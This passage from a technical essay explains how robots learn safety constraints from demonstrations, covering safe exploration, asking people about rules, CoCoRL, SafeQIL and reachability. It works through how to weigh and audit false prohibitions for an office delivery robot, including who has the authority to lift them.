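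Paths that earn the same reward need careful treatment. Yue and colleagues explain informally that a path must break a rule if it earns as much as the expert's but doesn't overlap with it. That would forbid one of two equally short corridors just because couriers used the other. Their formal definition is more lenient, and marks an action only if it would have earned more than the expert's.

Exploring can violate the constraint. BEAR goes wherever its estimates are weakest, with no limit on violations along the way. PCSE limits the estimated cost of violations, but the limit is loose at first. Suppose a violation adds at most 1 to the cost at each step, and each later step counts for 90 percent of the one before. The total cost of any policy then can't exceed 10, but the paper's formulas start with an allowance of at least 40, so the limit excludes nothing until the error estimate has fallen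 to a quarter of its starting value. PCSE also favours policies with high rewards, because constraints are likely to lie where rewards are high, so it may lead the robot to forbidden places. This does no harm in a simulator, but in an office it could send a delivery robot into the server room to test whether it is allowed there.

### Trying a place cautiously

Research on *safe exploration* tries to prevent violations while the agent is still learning. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) starts from a region it knows to be safe, gradually expands that region, and then looks for the highest reward inside it. Its guarantees depend on regularity assumptions, which let measurements in one place support conclusions about places nearby. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports no violations in its tests, even during training,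 and guarantees this with high probability "under proper assumptions". Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) do not need a model of the environment, but their approach requires a *safe baseline policy*, a way of behaving that is safe from the start.

These conditions fit physical limits better than access rules. If the car park's ramp might be too steep for the robot, it can climb a metre, measure how much its wheels slip, and decide whether to go on. Slippage at one metre helps predict slippage at two. Access rules change abruptly at a doorway, so travelling safely along a hundred metres of corridor provides no evidence about whether the robot may enter the room at the end. Its sensors may also fail to detect a violation. If it enters a closed archive at night and nobody notices, it could wrongly conclude that the archive is open.

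A supervisor with a stop button makes a trial safer. But if the doubt is about an access rule, a supervisor who knows when to press the button could have answered the question before the trial.

### When asking fails

Zhang, Durfee and Singh rejected asking about every unknown feature because it would be "unbearably tedious" for the user. People who get too many questions may also start to answer without thinking, which would make their later answers less reliable. The 2018 paper suggests skipping irrelevant features and asking about only one member of a group if the whole group is known to share the same status, such as all the boxes in a room. Asking about a whole group at once works badly when its members don't share a status. If ten corridors each have an independent 8 percent chance of being forbidden, there is only a 43 percent chance that all ten are open, and the answer "no, not all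 of them" would leave the status of each corridor unknown.

Employees may say "no" too often out of caution, because they could be blamed for wrongly letting the robot into a room, while a needless refusal would probably go unnoticed. Suppose an employee always recognises forbidden places but also says "no" to 30 percent of the permitted ones. A "no" about the car park then raises the probability that it is forbidden from 8 percent to only about 22 percent, so the refusal is probably mistaken.

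Such refusals also make asking less valuable. If the robot obeys every answer and the penalty for a violation is 50, asking this employee is worth 5.4 instead of 8.2, barely more than the 5.2 for entering without asking. If the employee wrongly refused more than a third of the permitted places, entering without asking would be better. With a penalty of 500, asking the cautious employee is still better than staying out, while entering without asking is much worse.

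Mistaken permission is more dangerous when the penalty for a violation is large. Suppose instead that an employee wrongly says "yes" to one in five forbidden places and "no" to one in ten permitted ones. With a violation penalty of 500, asking is worth about −0.7, which is worse than avoiding the car park altogether. An engineer should take questions about dangerous places to the person responsible for the rule, even if that person takes longer to answer.

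Habit can lead people to report a prohibition that doesn't exist, just as it can lead them to avoid permitted states in their demonstrations. A courier who has avoided the west stairwell since its repair may say that nobody is allowed to use it. It is better for the engineer to ask where the rule comes from. The engineer can check an answer like "the building manager closed it in March," but "we never go that way" only repeats what the recordings show.

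Some questions are too coarse to answer correctly with yes or no, such as "May the robot open this door?" when the door may be open for a minute but not overnight. Zhang, Durfee and Singh therefore let the robot ask whether it may change a feature as long as it restores it afterwards. In their example, closing the door takes only one extra step, so the robot does better to plan to close it and use its question to ask about the carpet.

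Other questions are too hard for most people to answer. Both papers rely on features that people can recognise, such as carpets and boxes, and the 2020 paper states this assumption. Few people could say whether a robot arm may hold its seven joints at a given set of angles. They may still be able to guide the arm from one position to another without letting it touch anything, so for such constraints it is better to request a demonstration. Where people can neither answer nor demonstrate, they should be able to say that they don't know, so that the map doesn't include rules based on guesses.

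## Weighing needless restrictions against missed dangers

Sometimes a robot has to choose a route before anyone can tell it whether an unknown place along the way is permitted. It then needs a default, either to stay out or to go in if the place is probably permitted. There is a reasonable case for staying out, because a needless detour wastes a few minutes, while entering a chemical store by mistake could do far more harm. An engineer can also lift a needless restriction later but can't undo an injury. Some researchers therefore deliberately restrict their learners to demonstrated behaviour.

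### A guarantee from mixing demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* gives a proof that supports this caution. Its method, CoCoRL, learns from demonstrators whose goals are unknown. It assumes that they all kept within the same unknown limits on average totals, such as minutes per round spent in the goods lift.

Suppose one courier averages 6 minutes in the lift and another averages 2. A robot that copies each of them on half its rounds will average 4 minutes. If 6 and 2 are both within the limit, so is 4. CoCoRL applies this reasoning to many measured features at once. It describes each demonstrator π by a list of average totals f(π), and permits a new policy only if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

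f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λ_k f(π_k),

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. Every policy in it respects the true limits, even if the demonstrators were poor at their jobs.

The paper also proves that no larger set is certain to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, some set of limits fits all the demonstrations and still forbids that policy. So an engineer who has only the demonstrations and insists on certainty has to forbid everything outside the hull.

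The features determine what CoCoRL rules out. If they record the time spent in each room, every courier's total for the east corridor is zero, and so is every mixture's, so CoCoRL forbids the robot to enter it. If they record only distance and time, the robot may use the corridor as long as its totals match some mixture. But then it may also enter the server room, because those totals can't express a rule about one room. The guarantee holds only for rules that the chosen features can express.

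It also assumes that the averages are exact. With a limited number of recordings, the guarantee allows a small excess over each limit, which shrinks with more recordings. A stricter version removes this excess by permitting only policies that are in the hull for all possible values of the true averages within their margins of error. With few recordings, there may be no such policy, and the robot may do nothing at all.

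In 100 runs on ten-by-ten grids, with 20 possible goals and limits on how often the agent could visit ten of the cells, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies. With more demonstrations, its reward approached the highest possible for a safe policy. None of the rival methods that inferred rewards from the demonstrations learned safe policies, even in versions with a shared penalty for breaking rules.

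In a second test, a simulated car learned from left and right turns at a four-way intersection and then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL stayed safe, and in the driving tests it earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the program found no permitted way to drive, a default controller stopped the car before the intersection, for a reward of zero. The penalty-based methods broke the rules more often on the new task, likely because a penalty learned for one task is the wrong size for another, according to the paper. For example, a penalty of 5 would deter a courier from taking a forbidden shortcut worth 3, but not one worth 8.

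### Whether a restricted learner can do new tasks

The grid results partly support Kim and colleagues' objection that a learner limited to replaying experts can't generalise to new tasks. When the agent moved in the same way as the demonstrators, CoCoRL, which mixes demonstrations, did exactly as well as a program that picked the best demonstrated policy for each new goal.

The paper's driving test comes closest to a reply. No demonstration went straight on, so a program that picked among demonstrated policies failed, but CoCoRL succeeded. The test's features were quantities such as position, speed and heading, and the car could presumably go straight while keeping the totals for those features within the demonstrated range.

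The paper also proves that the loss of reward disappears with enough demonstrations, if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so and new tasks come from the same mix as the old ones. For optimal demonstrators, let N be the number of corners of the true safe set. The chance of losing any reward on a new task is at most δ once the number of demonstrators reaches

log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N).

With 20 corners and δ at 5 percent, the proof requires about 2,400 demonstrators, and with 100 corners about 15,200. These are worst-case figures, but they show how much variety the proof needs. Like the guarantee of Kim and colleagues, the proof doesn't cover a change in the mix of tasks. The paper didn't test CoCoRL against Kim and colleagues' method, so its experiments don't show which does better on new tasks.

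An appendix partly provides the three labels described earlier. With two features and three demonstrators, the demonstrators' totals form a triangle on a map. Policies inside the triangle are safe. Extending the sides past a corner marks out a wedge, and any policy in that wedge would have suited the demonstrator at that corner better than their own. If the demonstrators were optimal, and the differences between them mattered to what each wanted, those policies must break a limit. The remaining area, alongside the edges, is unknown. CoCoRL avoids it by default, but an engineer could use the map to decide which demonstrations to request next.

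### Lowering the value of undemonstrated states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026) presents SafeQIL, a softer method that discourages undemonstrated states without ruling them out. The paper criticises earlier neural methods for scoring a whole path by multiplying the scores of its steps. If 19 steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the path scores 0.008. The agent cannot raise the score after that bad step, so the constraint gives it no reason to return to safe behaviour.

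SafeQIL judges each state separately. It works with *Q-values*, estimates of the total future reward from taking an action in a state. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state came from the demonstrations, and the program replaces the task reward r with

φ × r + (1 − φ) × log φ.

For a task reward of 1, this gives 0.89 when φ is 0.9, 0.15 when it is 0.5, and −4.55 when it is 0.01. An agent that has strayed can therefore still gain by going back.

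SafeQIL also looks up a similar demonstrated state for each undemonstrated one, and penalises any Q-value above the demonstrated state's value. (The printed formula picks the least similar state, which is presumably a mistake.) The penalty lowers values but doesn't strictly cap them, so SafeQIL offers no guarantee like CoCoRL's. It also doesn't account for why a state is missing from the demonstrations, so it would discourage entering both the east corridor and the server room.

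People steered with a keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the average reward, then the average cost of violations. The variational method comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational method | No constraint | Human demonstrators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching goals | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
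| Circling within boundaries | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced violations by 30 to 92 percent compared with an agent under no constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* concludes that it also consistently reduced them compared with methods that infer an explicit constraint, which is true of Anwar and colleagues' method but not of the variational method. The variational method averaged fewer violations than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, though only barely on one of them, but it also earned a lower reward on all three. Each average comes from only three training runs, and on the button task SafeQIL's violations varied between runs by more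 than their average.

The human demonstrators are a better baseline for measuring how much reward SafeQIL loses through caution than the unconstrained agent, which earned some of its reward by breaking the rules. The demonstrators broke no rules and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so the rules alone don't explain SafeQIL's low rewards. On the pushing task, even the unconstrained agent earned far less than the demonstrators, which suggests that the task was hard to learn. On the button task, the unconstrained agent earned more than the demonstrators, so caution probably explains more of SafeQIL's shortfall there.

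The penalty on high Q-values may not explain why SafeQIL was safer. Without it, the average cost on the first task fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 2.7 to 14.0, so the penalty seems to have made training more consistent.

SafeQIL also makes false prohibitions hard to fix, because it never produces a list of what it prohibits. Its caution is spread across thousands of value estimates, so an engineer can't look up the entry for the east corridor and correct it.

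### When to stay out by default

If a robot can't ask, entering an unknown place is worthwhile on average when the probability p that the place is forbidden is below

G / (G + L),

where G is the gain from using the place if it is permitted and L is the loss from a violation. The gain is measured against the next best route. The table uses the car park's figures from the previous section and some made-up variations on them.

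| Situation | Gain | Loss | Enter if p is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary delivery | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| A nearly equal detour exists | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0% |
| Serious violation | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Serious, but a supervisor prevents nine in ten | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Serious, with twenty deliveries to make | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Irreversible harm | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

With a 5 percent prior, the robot should enter the east corridor in the first, fourth and fifth situations and stay out in the others. If the harm would be irreversible, the recordings could never justify entering, because demonstrators' absence from a place can't lower the probability of a prohibition below the prior. The robot then needs permission from someone who knows the rule.

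Caution does little harm when a robot has an easy alternative. It also does little harm when the robot will only repeat the rounds in its recordings, since it already has a permitted route for every task. Caution can do more harm when tasks change, because a false prohibition may block the way to each new destination.

The row with twenty deliveries applies only if somebody notices the first violation and keeps the robot out from then on, so that the loss occurs once while the gain from an open corridor recurs. If nobody noticed, the robot would repeat the violation on every delivery, and the threshold would drop back to 2 percent. A supervisor therefore helps both by stopping some violations and by keeping the others from recurring.

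Staying with demonstrated behaviour can itself be dangerous. A car trained on demonstrations that never use the hard shoulder may treat it as forbidden, even when swerving onto it is the only way to avoid a collision. Stopping was a safe fallback in CoCoRL's simulated intersection, but a delivery robot that stops in a fire exit is a hazard. Engineers need to test a fallback in the places where the robot is likely to use it before they rely on it.

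### Prohibitions that depend on the vehicle

Some prohibitions are correct for one machine and false for another. In control theory, the *failure set* contains states where something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains every state from which the machine cannot be sure of avoiding failure, even with its best response.

Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint learning recovers the tube. In their proof, the learner starts with no constraint and, because it varies its choices, has some chance of reaching every state. The best classifier then gives each state the score

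log(learner's visits / expert's visits),

which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. A safe expert never enters the tube, so every state in it gets an infinite score.

The proof also assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube, either through varied choices or over many tasks. Real demonstrators don't, so an open corridor they never visited gets the same infinite score as a state just before a crash.

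Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. Being a metre and a half from the top of a staircase, heading for it at full speed, is rightly forbidden for this robot. With brakes twice as strong it would stop within 1 metre, so the prohibition would be false for a robot with the new brakes.

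The shape of a prohibition gives some indication of its cause. If the strip near the stairs is forbidden because the old robot needs room to stop, most of the strip should disappear at half the speed, when the robot stops in half a metre. The strip should also disappear when the robot is moving away from the stairs. If the learned constraint forbids the strip at every speed and in every direction, stopping distance can't be the whole explanation. The demonstrations may have covered the area poorly, or there may be a rule against going near the stairs.

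Calculating the tube is more reliable. Qadri and colleagues computed it for a known obstacle from their simulated car's equations of motion, and compared it with what the learner had found. An engineer who knows where the stairs are and how the robot moves can do the same. If a forbidden state lies outside the computed tube, the prohibition needs another explanation. New recordings from the same robot also help, because they may eventually include states that earlier recordings missed, but they will never enter the tube.

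A constraint learned from a clumsy car forbids too much when it is applied to a more agile one. Qadri and colleagues expect the same when a constraint passes from a moderately agile car to a clumsier one, but their own definitions seem to rule this out. If the more agile car cannot avoid failure from a state, neither can the clumsier car, so forbidding that state does not restrict the clumsier car needlessly. The constraint can instead miss dangers, because the clumsier car has to start braking before it reaches any of the forbidden states. It is therefore safer to store the location of the hazard, such as a flight of stairs, as the permanent rule and to recompute the margin around it whenever the robot changes.

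### Checks before the robot uses a constraint

A low false positive rate isn't enough to approve a learned constraint. Suppose a building has 1,000 states, 20 of them forbidden, and a learner finds all 20. If its false positive rate is 5 percent, it also marks 49 of the 980 permitted states as forbidden, so 71 percent of its 69 prohibitions are false. To bring that share below 10 percent, it could make at most two false prohibitions, a false positive rate of about 0.2 percent.

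Testing permitted states can't easily confirm such a low rate. Suppose the building manager supplies 60 randomly chosen rooms known to be open, and the learner has marked none of them as prohibited. The engineer can then be about 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 5 percent, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 49 false prohibitions. Establishing a rate below 0.2 percent would take about 1,500 such rooms, more than the building has. Checking the prohibitions themselves is quicker. In this example, a random sample of 20 would contain about 14 false ones, and a person could review all 69 in an afternoon.

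The 60 rooms are still worth testing, as long as they include places that couriers rarely visit. Rooms taken from withheld courier rounds would mostly be on the usual routes, where false prohibitions are least likely.

The rules that real demonstrators follow are often unknown. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so their benchmark adds known rules to simulated environments and trains experts to follow them. An engineer can apply the same method to a simulated floor by closing some rooms, leaving others open but without deliveries, and counting how many of the open ones the learner forbids. The benchmark reports only violations and the reward collected before them, not this count.

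The engineer can next test the learner on new goals by training it on rounds to nine destinations, checking whether it leaves a route open to the tenth, and repeating this with each destination held out in turn. Such a test would have exposed the flaw in the network trained on a single goal in Kim and colleagues' maze.

The constraint also needs testing under changed conditions, as in two experiments with CoCoRL. In one, the agent learned on a grid where a fifth of its moves were random and then ran on a grid where none were. In the other, a car learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Policies copied directly from the demonstrations became unsafe in both, while CoCoRL's limits on totals still held. The engineer could test the delivery robot on a wet floor, with a heavier load or with new brakes, and should count false prohibitions as well as violations.

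In a simulation with known rules, the engineer can also measure how much reward is lost by using the learned constraint. The engineer trains one policy under the true constraint and another under the learned one, then compares their rewards on the same tasks. The engineer should report the reward on the worst task as well as the average, because an average can hide a complete failure on a rare task.

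The comparison needs a good reference policy. On a small grid, a program can calculate the best safe reward exactly, and any agent that earns more must have broken a rule. In larger simulations, the reference is a trained agent, which may have been trained badly. Liu, Luo and colleagues found that agents with learned constraints sometimes outperformed their reference experts in the easier environments. A small gap in reward between an agent and its reference therefore doesn't prove that the learned constraint is accurate. A third policy, trained without any unknown constraint, helps to explain why an agent earns little reward. If the third policy also earns little, poor training is probably the cause.

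Each prohibition that passes these tests should have a written reason, for example:

| Prohibition | Reason | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Server room | Couriers passed up a shortcut through it, and the manager confirmed the rule | A decision by the manager |
| Within 2 metres of the stairs, heading for them at full speed | This robot can't stop in time | A stopping test with new brakes |
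| East corridor | Precaution, because no courier had a reason to go there | A visit by a courier, or the manager's permission |

The third reason is legitimate as long as the record labels it a precaution. Without the label, someone who reads the map a year later will probably mistake the precaution for a rule.

The company needs a way to lift prohibitions. False ones tend to last because nothing noticeable happens when the robot obeys them, so the robot should log every delivery that a prohibition blocks or delays. If the log shows that avoiding the east corridor added 40 minutes to deliveries last week, somebody has a reason to question the prohibition. The log should go to a named person with the authority to lift prohibitions, and every prohibition should have a review date in case the log never prompts a question.

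Lifted prohibitions also need a permanent record outside the learner. If the engineer deletes the mark on the east corridor and later retrains the learner on the same sixty rounds, the mark will come back. To prevent this, the engineer can keep a separate list of places that people have confirmed as open, which overrides whatever the learner infers. The list also records who confirmed each place and when, in case a confirmation turns out to be wrong.
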